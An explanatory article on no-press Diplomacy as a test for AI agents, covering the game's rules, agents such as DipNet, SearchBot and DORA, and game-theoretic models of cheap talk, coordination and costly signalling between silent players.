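# No-press rules for AI agents: coordinating through actions without cheap talk

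## The rules of Diplomacy with and without messages

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom commands a European great power in the years before the First World War. Players negotiate before every turn, form alliances and often break them. No-press Diplomacy has the same map, pieces and orders, but players may not send each other messages, so they can only win allies through their moves.

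AI researchers adopted the silent version as a test for agents that must cooperate and compete at once. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) built DipNet, the first agent to learn the game with a deep neural network. In 2022 Meta AI introduced Diplodocus for the silent game and Cicero for the game with conversation (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026). In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) used the silent game to test a fine-tuned language model. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) takes some of its test scenarios from logs of no-press games.

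### Orders and strength

The board has 75 land and sea provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. A power may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre it controls. Six powers start with three centres and Russia starts with four, leaving twelve unowned. The first player to control 18, a majority, wins. If nobody reaches 18, the surviving players can agree to a draw. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the sixth edition of the rulebook, players get their countries at random, and chance plays no part after that.

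Each game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn. In the standard game, the players talk for 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. Then every player secretly writes an order for each of their units, and all seven reveal their orders together. After the Fall turn, they recount the centres and build or remove units to match.

A unit can hold, which means staying put, or move to a neighbouring province, which is also how it attacks. It can also support another unit, adding its strength to that unit's move or defence. A fleet at sea can convoy an army from one coast to another.

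Every unit has a strength of one, and a province has room for one unit. If Germany sends an army from Berlin into empty Silesia while Russia sends one there from Warsaw, their strengths are equal and neither gets in, which players call a bounce. A lone attack on a unit that holds its ground also fails, because an attacker always needs more strength than the defender. A unit can add its strength to another unit's attack or defence by supporting it. If a French army in Marseilles attacks a German army in Burgundy with support from a second French army in Gascony, the attack has a strength of two against one, and the German army has to leave. If another German unit had supported the defence, both sides would have had a strength of two and nothing would have moved.

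A unit that supports another can't move that turn, and its order has to name the exact move it supports. Support for an army's move from Munich to Silesia has no effect if that army moves to Tyrolia instead. An enemy can cut support by attacking the supporting unit. Even a failed attack cuts support, unless it comes from the province where the supported fight is taking place.

A unit can support or convoy another player's unit. In one rulebook example, an English army travels from London to Tunis in a single turn along a chain of three fleets, the last of them French. A player also cannot refuse support. In another example, Austria orders two armies into Budapest so that they will bounce and keep it empty, but Russia ruins the plan by supporting one of them.

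### Why players need each other

A power that starts with three centres needs fifteen more to win. Only twelve are free at the start, and all seven players want them, so the rest must come from other players, whose units are as strong as the attacker's. Two evenly matched neighbours can attack each other for a long time without gaining ground, but a supporting unit from a third power might decide the fight in one turn. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) calls cooperation "almost essential" to victory, even though only one player can win.

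Calhamer, the game's designer, deliberately let players lie and break alliances. His 1974 account, *The Invention of Diplomacy*, traces the idea partly to the card game Hearts, which he and his friends found best when everyone else combined against the leader. He allowed deception because it was realistic, and because enforcing agreements would have meant bringing contract law into a parlour game. Talk in Diplomacy is therefore what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning messages that use up no resources, bind no one, and can't be checked by the receiver when they arrive. In an example from the rulebook, a Russian player promises to leave Prussia but holds there, which blocks the German army that was counting on the space and the fleet behind it.

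Even honest allies can fail to coordinate. Suppose Germany has an army in Munich, Austria has one in neighbouring Bohemia, Italy has one in neighbouring Tyrolia, and Austria and Italy both want Germany out. If one attacks and the other supports, the attack has a strength of two against Germany's one and succeeds. If both attack, each has a strength of one and Germany stays. If both support, there is no attack and Germany also stays. Each would rather attack, since the attacker gets Munich and its supply centre, but each would rather support than have the plan fail. We can call this the support game. With messages, Austria and Italy can agree on their roles in two sentences.

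### Press, public press and no-press

"Press" is the players' word for messages. It probably comes from postal play, in which people wrote letters to one another and put out "press releases" for everyone to read. In *On the Play of Postal Diplomacy*, Calhamer (1966) described the roughly seven pages of letters he sent as Germany before the first move of a 1963 game. He offered Austria, Russia and Italy a four-way alliance, Austria and Russia a three-way alliance in case Italy stayed out, and each of those two a separate pact in case the other stayed out. Italy stayed out, and Austria and Russia accepted. He probably could not have conveyed an offer with that many conditions through the movements of three German units.

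Paquette and colleagues list three main variants. In a press game, also called full press, any two players can exchange private messages. In public press, every message goes to everyone. In no-press, or gunboat, players cannot send messages. The playing site vDiplomacy offers a fourth variant, rulebook press, which allows private messages except while players are ordering retreats and builds. The official rules forbid discussion in those phases, so even the standard game has short stretches of no-press.

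Researchers have added versions of the rules that suit machines. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, used restricted press, in which programs exchange proposals in a fixed format instead of sentences. Language models have brought back messages written in sentences, sometimes with a limit on how many rounds players can exchange. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) allows five rounds of messages per phase, in a variant of the game that has no single winner.

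No-press players can still communicate through their orders. In every variant, all orders become public after each turn, including those that fail. vDiplomacy advises its players to show goodwill by not attacking someone or by supporting that person's units, and to open the large map, because failed supports appear only there. A signal is a move that a player chooses at least partly to communicate something to the others. Some games also accept orders that cannot succeed, and Paquette and colleagues note that this opens a side channel for communication.

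The rules make signals less useful than messages in at least two ways. First, every player sees them, so two players can't plot in private. Second, a message arrives before the orders it is about, but an order becomes visible only after all players have submitted theirs. If Austria and Italy both plan to attack Munich, for example, neither learns of the other's plan until both have ordered the attack.

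Kramár and colleagues describe press and no-press as "exactly the same game" except for the ability to communicate. In both versions, players may give any legal order, whatever they said beforehand, and the next position on the board depends only on the orders, so talk can affect the result only by changing what players order. An experimenter can therefore run the same agents with and without the message channel and attribute any systematic difference in play to the channel.

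Comparing games with and without messages isolates the effect of silence only if the players are the same. People who sign up for gunboat games may differ in skill or temperament from people who sign up to negotiate, so comparing their games would mix any such difference with the effect of silence. Kramár and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their negotiating and silent agents the same underlying policy, meaning the same learned rule for choosing moves.

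### Scores and the one-versus-six test

Draws are common. About 60% of the human games that Paquette and colleagues collected ended in one, so a good deal depends on how a draw counts. The rulebook splits it equally among the survivors. Gray and colleagues mostly used the sum-of-squares score, which takes account of size. If Cᵢ is the number of centres that player i controls at the end, then

score of player i = Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²)

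If three players survive with 16, 12 and 6 centres, the squares are 256, 144 and 36, which total 436, so they score 58.7%, 33.0% and 8.3%. An equal split would give each 33.3%. Under sum-of-squares scoring, a leader who can't reach 18 still has a reason to grow, and the others have a reason to prevent it.

The seven scores always add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average one seventh each, or about 14.3%. This is the baseline for the one-versus-six test, in which one agent plays against six copies of another. The countries are not equally strong (in the human games Turkey won 7.2% of the time and Italy 3.6%), so the tester has to rotate the single agent through them or assign its country at random.

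The result is often lopsided. Gray and colleagues' agent, SearchBot, averaged 51.1% against six copies of DipNet, while one DipNet averaged 0.7% against six SearchBots. But the test doesn't always rank the agents. The same researchers compared two weaker agents, one trained only to imitate people and a version of DipNet trained further by playing against itself. The imitator scored 7.5% against six self-trained agents, and a self-trained agent scored 10.5% against six imitators. Both scores are below the baseline, which skill alone can't explain. A likely reason is that the six identical agents share habits that suit one another and that the seventh player lacks.

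### Equilibrium, imitation and self-play

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. The support game has two obvious equilibria. In one, Austria attacks with Italy's support, and in the other, Italy attacks with Austria's support. In both cases, the attack would fail if one player switched roles alone. The definition gives no reason to prefer one equilibrium to the other.

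Nobody can compute an exact equilibrium for the full game, so SearchBot approximates one. Kramár and colleagues put the number of legal actions per turn at between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴, compared with fewer than 100 in chess. On each turn, SearchBot takes a short list of plausible sets of orders for every power and runs hundreds or thousands of rounds of calculation. In each round, it shifts every power towards the orders that would have done better against the others' choices. It then plays its own part of the result.

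The short list comes from imitation learning, which trains a model to predict and copy recorded human moves. DipNet learned this way from a collection of more than 150,000 games. When it had the player's preceding orders for that turn, it matched the human's order for a given unit about 61% of the time. Roughly two thirds of the games were press games with the messages left out, so players had discussed many of the recorded moves beforehand.

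*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes DORA, an agent that trains by self-play, meaning it plays against copies of itself. DORA starts from a randomly initialised network and plays many games. It approximates an equilibrium on every turn and trains the network on the results. It uses no human games, so nothing in its training ties its habits to those of human players.

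All of these methods can produce an agent that plays without sending messages. How does banning messages change the way these agents coordinate? How much less do they cooperate? And why would researchers who want machines to cooperate remove the easiest way to do it?

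## What free, non-binding talk can achieve

Promises in Diplomacy are free and non-binding, but a sensible player can still have reason to listen to them. In *Cheap Talk*, a survey for economists, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that words have no direct effect on payoffs but can change what a listener does, which affects everybody, including the speaker. If Austria persuades Italy to support an attack on Munich and then doesn't attack, Munich stays German and Austria gains nothing from the lie. They also criticize economists who assume that players will always reach a good outcome once they can talk. A lot depends on how far the players' interests agree.

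### What counts as cheap talk

Cheap talk is free, non-binding and impossible to check, and it is usually also direct. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, require it to be unmediated, so no third party can collect the messages and pass on only some of them.

To put this formally, start with a game in which player i's payoff is uᵢ(a, t), where a lists everyone's actions and t lists everyone's private information. Then add a stage before the actions in which the players exchange messages m. The messages are cheap talk if

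- payoffs are still uᵢ(a, t), whatever m was;
- every player can still choose any action that was open to them before;
- every player can send any message, whatever they privately know.

A binding contract breaks the condition on actions because the people who sign it can no longer act as they like, or face a penalty if they do. Verifiable evidence breaks the condition on messages because only a player who has the evidence can show it. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, traces the theory of such evidence to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, in which informed players can keep quiet but can't lie. A costly signal breaks the condition on payoffs. The standard example is an education so demanding that only able job applicants find it worth the effort, so an employer can infer ability from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful.

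Lying can badly hurt a Diplomacy player if the others stop trusting them. The message is still cheap talk, because the harm comes from what the others later choose to do. If the player felt bad about lying, it would no longer be cheap talk, because sending the false message would itself make them worse off. In Kartik's model, lying directly lowers the sender's payoff.

### The support game in silence

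In the support game, Austria and Italy take Munich only if one attacks and the other supports. In this example, the attacker then gets 3 and the supporter gets 2, while any other combination gives both 0. Austria's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Italy attacks | Italy supports |
|---|---|---|
| Austria attacks | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Austria supports | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Economists call this kind of game the battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to go to the opera or a prize fight.

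If Austria and Italy can't talk, and nothing else marks one of them out as the attacker, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is a mixed one, in which each chooses at random. Let p be the probability that Austria attacks. Italy then expects 3(1 − p) from attacking and 2p from supporting. Italy will only leave the choice to chance if these are equal:

3(1 − p) = 2p, so p = 3/5.

By the same reasoning, Italy also attacks with probability 3/5. The attack succeeds when exactly one of the two attacks, which happens with probability 2 × 3/5 × 2/5, or 48%. Both attack 36% of the time, and both support 16% of the time. Each has an expected payoff of 3 × 2/5 = 1.2.

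This result is bad for both players. Even the supporter gets 2 when the plan works, so either player would do better by giving way completely if the other could know about it.

The figure of 1.2 is a pessimistic estimate of how well silent players can do. If some feature of the position makes both think of the same attacker, they can match every time without talking.

### Agreeing on who attacks

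If Austria alone can send messages, the coordination problem disappears. Austria writes that it will attack, Italy supports it, and Austria gets 3 while Italy gets 2. If both can send messages, both may claim the better role of attacker.

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied this problem for firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. His approach carries over to the support game. Suppose both players announce a role at the same moment and carry out those roles if they fit together. Otherwise they play as if nobody had spoken, which is worth 1.2 to each. Let q be the probability that a player announces "attack". Announcing "attack" is worth 3(1 − q) + 1.2q, and announcing "support" is worth 2q + 1.2(1 − q). The two are equal at q = 9/13, or about 69%. Each player's expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.75, and the attack succeeds 70% of the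 time instead of 48%.

Further rounds of announcements help, but less each time. With two rounds, each player expects a payoff of 1.96, and with three, just under 2. They can never expect more than 2, however long they talk, because a player who will have more chances to settle later has more reason to insist now. With three rounds to go, each player claims the attack 96% of the time. Farrell concludes that, in general, cheap talk can't bring complete coordination if there is even a small amount of conflict.

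The limit equals the supporter's payoff because a player who is tired of arguing can always tell the other to choose. Farrell and Rabin report that Rabin proved a related result in 1994. With enough rounds of talk, in every plausible equilibrium, each player expects at least as much as they would get in the other player's favourite equilibrium.

Austria and Italy could both do better by tossing a coin to decide who attacks. The plan would then always succeed, and each would expect (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. They don't need a coin they both trust, because they can simulate the toss with messages, as Farrell and Rabin describe in a footnote. Both players name "odd" or "even" at the same moment. If they name the same word, Austria attacks. Otherwise, Italy does. If either player picks its word at random, the chance of a match is one half whatever the other says, so the other can't tilt the result. The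 loser has no reason to back out, since supporting is worth 2 and a second attack on Munich would be worth nothing.

Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery, or joint lottery. The odds can be uneven. For example, each player could name a digit from 0 to 9, and Austria could attack if the last digit of the sum is 5 or less. Austria would then attack 60% of the time, and its expected payoff would be 2.6, compared with 2.4 for Italy.

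The words must arrive at the same time. If the players use letters or online chat, whoever answers second can choose the winner. Sending the words to a neutral friend would prevent this, but the friend would be a mediator, and the exchange would no longer be cheap talk in Aumann and Hart's sense.

Farrell and Rabin doubt that people often settle things this way. They expect each player to argue for his or her preferred equilibrium, and note that a rigid social convention may then do better than talk. So talk could achieve 2.5 for two equal players, but something nearer 2 may be more realistic if both are stubborn.

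### Which announcements to believe

These calculations assume that players do what they have agreed. Farrell and Rabin give two tests for whether a listener should expect that. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has reason to do what they announced. They consider a message that passes both tests highly credible.

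Austria's announcement that it will attack Munich passes both tests. If Italy believes it and supports, Austria gets 3 from attacking and 0 from supporting, so the message is self-committing. It is also self-signalling, because if Austria secretly meant to support, it would not want Italy to believe the message. Both would then support and nobody would attack. An announcement that Austria will support also passes both tests in the same way. The support game is difficult only because two credible announcements can contradict each other.

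Now suppose Austria could instead seize an undefended Italian centre, worth 4, while Italy's army is supporting the attack on Munich. Austria would still like Italy to believe that it will attack Munich, but if Italy does, Austria will take the Italian centre. The message fails both tests, so Italy should ignore it.

Talk has the same problem in the prisoner's dilemma. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners choose how hard to work on a joint project. They get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the slacker gets 8. A promise to work hard is worthless because the speaker wants the other to work hard in any case, and gains by slacking whatever the other does. Even a listener who believed the promise would do better to slack. Farrell and Rabin add that, in experiments with moderate stakes, people often behave as though they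 want to cooperate if the other does. For such people the game is one of coordination, and talk might help them.

### Aumann's stag hunt

Some messages pass one test and fail the other, and theorists disagree about whether to believe them. The best-known case is from Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Farrell and Rabin retell it with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, who each choose between hunting stag and hunting rabbits. Artemis's payoff comes first.

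| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt rabbits. The stag equilibrium is better for both but riskier. If Artemis thinks Calliope will hunt stag with probability p, her expected payoff is 9p from stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from rabbits. Stag is the better choice only if p is above 7/8.

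Suppose Artemis tells Calliope that she will hunt stag. The message is self-committing because, if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. But it is not self-signalling. If Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 when Calliope hunts stag and only 7 when Calliope hunts rabbits too. She therefore wants Calliope to hunt stag whatever she plans to do herself, and would send the same message either way. Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from it. Calliope should hunt rabbits unless she was already more than 7/8 sure that Artemis would hunt stag.

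Farrell had argued that players should believe a self-committing message, and Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, presents this as the main point on which Farrell and Aumann differ. Farrell and Rabin admit the force of Aumann's argument, but still suspect that talk would do "a good deal" to get the hunters to choose the stag. Elsewhere in their survey, they observe that announcing a plan can change it, because the announcement changes what the speaker expects the listener to do. A fixed fact, such as a job applicant's ability, doesn't change when it is announced.

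Whether Calliope should believe Artemis seems to depend largely on when Artemis decides what to hunt. If she decided before she spoke, Aumann is right that her words carry no information about the decision. If she is still deciding, she has every reason to hunt stag if she expects Calliope to believe her, and will hunt rabbits if she doesn't. Calliope's trust or doubt would then prove justified either way, so the payoffs alone can't settle the question. A mild dislike of lying on Artemis's part would settle it in favour of trust, because she can gain at most 1 by deceiving Calliope.

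Players who offer an alliance in Diplomacy often want the offer believed whether or not they mean to keep it. Austria and Russia, for example, can both enter the border province of Galicia on the first turn, and they commonly discuss leaving it empty. Russia wants Austria to stay out if Russia means to keep the bargain, and wants this even more if Russia means to march in. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about two firms that each offer to cut output if the other does. They add that the offer would become self-signalling, meaning that a firm would want it believed only if it were true, if the punishment for cheating left a cheat worse off than if nobody had made a deal.

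### When nobody listens

Every game with cheap talk also has an equilibrium in which the talk means nothing. Suppose Italy ignores whatever Austria writes. Austria then has no reason to make its messages reflect its plans, and if they don't, Italy is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. In the support game, the two players could exchange letters for half an hour and then each attack with probability 3/5, as in the silent game.

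Adding messages therefore preserves every equilibrium of the silent game and only adds new ones. A theorist who predicts that players will coordinate once they can talk needs a further reason to expect them to reach one of the new equilibria.

Farrell and Rabin imagine an employer with a demanding job and an undemanding one, and an applicant, Sally, who knows whether her own ability is high or low. Sally and the employer both want her to have the job that suits her ability. In the babbling equilibrium, the employer ignores what she says and always gives her the undemanding job. Farrell and Rabin call this absurd, because Sally can say "my ability is high" in plain English and has no motive to lie. People start from the usual meaning of a speaker's words, then consider the speaker's incentives when deciding whether to believe them.

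The same assumption also rules out some equilibria in which the speaker reveals information she would do better to withhold. In another of their examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells the employer before it hires her, it will give her the right job at modest pay. If she keeps quiet, it should hire her as a manager at higher pay and let her choose the task. There is an equilibrium in which she always tells, but it requires the employer to interpret every possible sentence, even a flat refusal to answer, as naming one of the tasks. The assumption rules this out because an employer who speaks English would understand the refusal.

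Both arguments apply only to speakers who already share a language, as two people playing Diplomacy or two language models do. Programs that have learned only from self-play and exchange arbitrary symbols have no established meanings to rely on, so babbling is a reasonable outcome for them.

### Vague messages between partial allies

Every unit's position in Diplomacy is public, so a player's private information is mostly about people, such as what France has promised in its letters or whether Turkey would settle for a draw. An ally may want to share some of this and exaggerate the rest. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much information a speaker can convey to a listener when their interests partly agree.

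Suppose Italy has been corresponding with France and knows how much help it will need against a French attack. Call this need t, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Austria can't see t. It wants to send exactly t, but Italy always wants slightly more, t + b, and both sides know the bias b. If Austria sends y, its loss is (y − t)² and Italy's is (y − t − b)². Economists call this the uniform-quadratic case.

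Exact messages can't work. If Austria believed whatever number Italy gave, Italy would add b to it. If Austria then subtracted b, Italy would add 2b, and so on without end. But if Austria recognises only a few messages, such as "a little", "some" and "a lot", Italy can exaggerate only by a whole step, which may bring far more help than it wants. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium, the speaker divides the range into intervals and reveals only which one contains the truth.

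The boundaries come from the cases in which Italy is undecided. Austria responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval, because that is its best guess. At a boundary aᵢ, Italy's preferred amount aᵢ + b must lie exactly halfway between the midpoints on either side. Utgoff (2005), in *Credible Signaling in the "Letter of Recommendation" Game*, goes through the algebra, which gives

aᵢ₊₁ = 2aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁ + 4b, and therefore aᵢ = i·a₁ + 2i(i − 1)b.

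Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The maximum number of messages is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

If b = 1/20, Italy always wants help worth 0.05 more than Austria would choose to send. Three messages give 2 × 3 × 2/20 = 0.6, and four give 1.2, which is above the limit of 1, so Italy can send at most three distinct messages. The last boundary must be 1, so 3a₁ + 0.6 = 1, which puts the first boundary at 2/15, or about 0.133, and the second at 7/15, or about 0.467.

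| Italy's need | Message | Help from Austria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | "a little" | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | "some" | 0.300 |
| 0.467 to 1 | "a lot" | 0.733 |

The message "a little" is the most precise because Italy would never exaggerate downwards. Even these three vague messages cut Austria's average loss by about 81%, from 0.083 with no information to 0.016.

Communication gets coarser as interests move apart. With a bias of 1/10, Italy can send only two messages, with the boundary at 0.3. With a bias of 1/4 or more, no message it sends should influence Austria. Equilibria with fewer messages always exist too, including the babbling one. Crawford and Sobel showed, under further assumptions, that before the speaker learns the truth, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most messages. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*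 (2021), Kono and Kandori found and fixed errors in the proof that these equilibria exist, though the theorem itself was correct.

Later theorists found that players can sometimes beat these limits. Crawford and Sobel's speaker sends a single message that always arrives. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) occasionally replace the message with a random one. With a bias of 1/10 and an error in one message out of 126, the speaker can use three messages instead of two, and the listener's average loss falls slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0300. This works because Austria can't be sure that Italy really sent "a little", so it sends somewhat more help than the message calls for. Italy wanted that extra help, so it has less reason to exaggerate.

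Conversation can also help. Blume and colleagues describe a 2004 result by Krishna and Morgan in which the speaker first makes a rough statement while both sides exchange random messages, much like the "odd or even" toss. The outcome determines whether the speaker gives more detail or the conversation ends. A speaker who dislikes this risk will reveal more in the rough statement. In 2003, Aumann and Hart showed that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even if only one side has anything to report. Even a rule that allowed one short message per turn would therefore limit what the players could achieve by talking.

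### What a ban on messages removes

The no-press rule removes all of these uses of talk, but they differ in kind, and a given position may involve only some of them.

- Players lose the easiest way to break a tie. In the support game, moving from silence to a fair coin toss is worth 1.3 to each player. Stubborn players who only announce roles would get at most 0.8 of that.
- They can't announce their intentions before orders are due. This hurts most when joining in is risky, as it is for the stag hunters, who each need to be 7/8 sure of the other.
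- They can't agree on an exact joint plan. Every additional option is another chance to support the wrong move. If Austria and Italy could reach two equally valuable targets, and had no hint about which to choose, they would match only 24% of the time in silence and each would expect 0.6. With messages, the second target would make no difference.
- They can't deal in private. If Austria and Italy announced their attack on Munich to the whole table, Germany could order another unit to support the defence, and the attack would fail. Public press has this drawback as well, so a comparison between public press and no-press would not measure the loss.
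- They can't lie in words. In Crawford and Sobel's equilibria nobody is fooled, since the listener knows how the speaker chooses messages and discounts them correctly. But Farrell and Rabin note that real people seem to lie less than the theory predicts, which gives listeners a reason to be trusting and gives liars something to exploit. A player who would have believed Russia's promise about Galicia may be better off without it.

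## Moves that carry messages

Silent players can use their orders to show goodwill, suggest a particular attack, or propose a draw. Paquette and colleagues base their account of these signals on Simon Szykman's *Communication in No-Press Diplomacy*, a 1995 essay in The Diplomatic Pouch, an online magazine for Diplomacy players. Szykman spends little time on declaring war because an attack is clear on its own, whereas friendly proposals need more thought.

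### Offers, suggestions and requests

An obvious way to offer peace is to support one of the other power's units. On the first turn, Italy can order its army in Venice to support the Austrian fleet in neighboring Trieste. Even if the fleet moves and the support has no effect, Austria will probably understand the offer.

A player can suggest a move by supporting or convoying it before the other power orders it. If a German unit in Holland supports a French move from Picardy to Belgium, France can conclude that Germany would like a French army in Belgium. A player can also request help by ordering a move that depends on it. If Turkey wants Austria's fleet in the Ionian Sea to convoy its army from Greece to Naples, it orders the army to move there, and Austria can see that the move needs its fleet.

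Neighbours often want to keep a province between them empty. France can propose this for Burgundy by ordering one army there from Marseilles and another from Paris. The two armies bounce, which also keeps out a lone German army from Munich, and Germany can see that France used two armies to keep the province empty. Szykman calls this risky, because France will probably want both armies elsewhere on the next turn and can't tell whether Germany has agreed. Russia and Austria can keep Galicia empty with one unit each by bouncing there every turn. Neighbours can also use no units and just hope the other stays out, but if France sends its armies to Spain and Picardy, it may find a German army in Burgundy.

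Switzerland is neutral and no unit can enter it, so an order to convoy another player's army there makes sense only as a gesture of peace. When three powers remain, one can propose a draw by ordering such a convoy for one army from each of the other two. It can reinforce the proposal by waiving builds (declining new units it has earned), since a player who wants no more units is presumably not planning to expand. Szykman advises players to form a stalemate line first, a position that no attack can break, so that nobody can take advantage of the offer.

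### Spare units, double meanings and a public audience

A player who writes a letter can still use every unit to fight, but a unit used to signal usually isn't attacking or defending anything, so Szykman advises players to wait until they have one to spare. Some orders signal and defend at the same time, such as France's bounce in Burgundy, which protects France and also serves as a proposal.

The same order can also mean several things. Suppose England orders a convoy for a German unit from Holland to Norway to suggest an alliance against Russia. Germany may take this as an offer of transport and order the unit to Norway on the next turn. If England has meanwhile decided to attack Norway with its own unit, Germany wastes a move and may feel cheated. A support order meant as a general sign of goodwill can cause worse trouble if the other power counts on getting it again and loses a supply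 centre without it.

Every player can see these signals, so Szykman tells players to study all the orders, including those that don't name their own power. A distant power may be asking them to attack a neighbour, or asking the neighbour to attack them. Signals can also name a target indirectly, as when a power suggests attacking Russia by suggesting an attack on Smyrna after Russia has eliminated Turkey.

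These problems can all arise in the support game. Austria might offer Italy the better role by supporting an Italian attack on Munich. But if Italy makes Austria the same offer that turn, they learn only that each was willing to help. If both then accept, they both attack and fail. Germany has also read both offers and can prepare.

### When the cost makes a move believable

Szykman warns that no-press players also deceive and betray each other, and has heard people say that it is easier to betray an ally they have never spoken to. Austria therefore has to decide how much Italy's support for Trieste reveals about Italy's intentions. A sacrifice can make a signal more believable, but only if a dishonest sender would lose more by making it than an honest one.

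Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed this by putting numbers on the education example. Able applicants are worth 2 to an employer and less able ones are worth 1. An amount y of education costs a less able applicant y and an able one only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less able applicants don't bother with education if 1 > 2 − y*, and able ones get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when

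1 < y* < 2.

If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

Spence's example also shows how a signal can be wasteful. Any education requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups perfectly, so if the employer demands 1.9, able applicants pay 0.95 to prove what they could have proved for little more than 0.5. If half the applicants are able, an employer who ignored education would pay everyone 1.5. Able applicants always end up with less than that after paying for their education, so in this case both groups would be better off without the signal.

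In Diplomacy, the main thing a player gives up by issuing an order is whatever else the unit could have done. An Italian player who plans to take Trieste gives up a surprise attack by supporting the fleet there, while one who wants peace gives up very little. The support is therefore decent evidence of what Italy wants. If the supporting unit had nothing else to do, a hostile Italy could have given the support just as easily. A waived build is more informative, because an extra unit is worth more to a player who intends to keep fighting.

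Austria also needs to know whether Italy will stay friendly once Austria lowers its guard. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) models this problem for people and other animals that help each other. Its formulas can be applied to Italy and Austria. Suppose Italy has supported Trieste, and Austria is deciding whether to move its units away from the Italian border. If it keeps them there, each player gets a payoff of 1. If it moves them and Italy keeps the peace, each gets 2. If it moves them and Italy attacks, Italy gets 3 and Austria gets 0.

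Let c be the cost of the support to Italy and b its value to Austria. Let V be the weight that Italy gives to Austria's payoff compared with its own, perhaps because Austria is holding back Turkey. Then

- Italy keeps the peace if 2 + 2V > 3, so V must be above 1/2;
- an Italy that doesn't care about Austria (V = 0) gains 3 − 1 = 2 from being trusted and then attacking, so it will fake friendship whenever c is below 2;
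- an Italy that means to keep the peace will give the support if V(b + 1) + 1 > c.

If the support is worth 1 to Austria and Italy loses slightly more than 2 by giving it, the signal works almost perfectly, because only players with V above 1/2 are willing to accept that loss. But if the support is useless to Austria, even the friendliest Italy (V = 1) will accept a loss of no more than 2, which isn't enough to rule out a fake.

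A support that has no effect can still signal friendliness when betrayal is less tempting. If a successful attack gave Italy only 2.2, an Italy that didn't care about Austria would sacrifice at most 1.2 to be trusted, while a friendly one with V = 0.8 would sacrifice up to 1.8 to give a support that did nothing. An unused support for Trieste should therefore be most convincing when Italy has little to gain by attacking.

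*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) argues that honest signals don't have to leave the sender worse off, contrary to a common view. In its models, an honest sender may lose nothing, or even benefit from the signal itself, as long as sending a false one wouldn't be worthwhile. If Italy really wants Austria to survive, supporting Trieste may be the best use of its army. Austria can still believe the signal, because an Italy that wanted Trieste would be giving something up by supporting it.

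### How much to risk on a first offer

The size of the first offer matters too. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) argues that players can reassure each other with costly signals if trustworthy players are more willing to take risks to cooperate. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. The players couldn't send messages, so a cooperative first move was their only signal.

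Each pair played two rounds, and in each round both players simultaneously chose to cooperate or defect. The table shows the second-round payoffs. "Benign" players preferred mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner, and "hostile" players preferred the reverse. Players knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was benign.

| Outcome for the player | Benign player | Hostile player |
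|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Defects on a partner who cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Cooperates with a partner who defects | $0 | $0 |

The first round paid the same amounts multiplied by a factor α, which ranged from 0.2 to 2. Suppose one player in three is benign. A hostile player who cooperates in the first round gives up α/3 dollars, whatever the partner does. If the partner is benign and is fooled, the hostile player gains about 2/3 of a dollar in the second round. That happens one time in three, so the average gain is 2/9 of a dollar, and the trick loses money if α is above 2/3. A benign player who cooperates expects to lose α/9 dollars in the first round and gain 2/9 of a dollar in the second, so cooperating pays if α is below 2. When α is between 2/3 and 2, only benign players should cooperate in the first round, and their partners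 can trust the signal completely.

The players followed this pattern only roughly. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when α was 0.2, and nearly 85% when it was 2. But high stakes also discouraged benign players from cooperating, so pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate. Even then, 60 to 80% of these pairs failed to cooperate when the initial chance of a benign partner was one in three. This suggests that a first offer in Diplomacy should put something at risk, such as a border province, but probably not a home supply centre.

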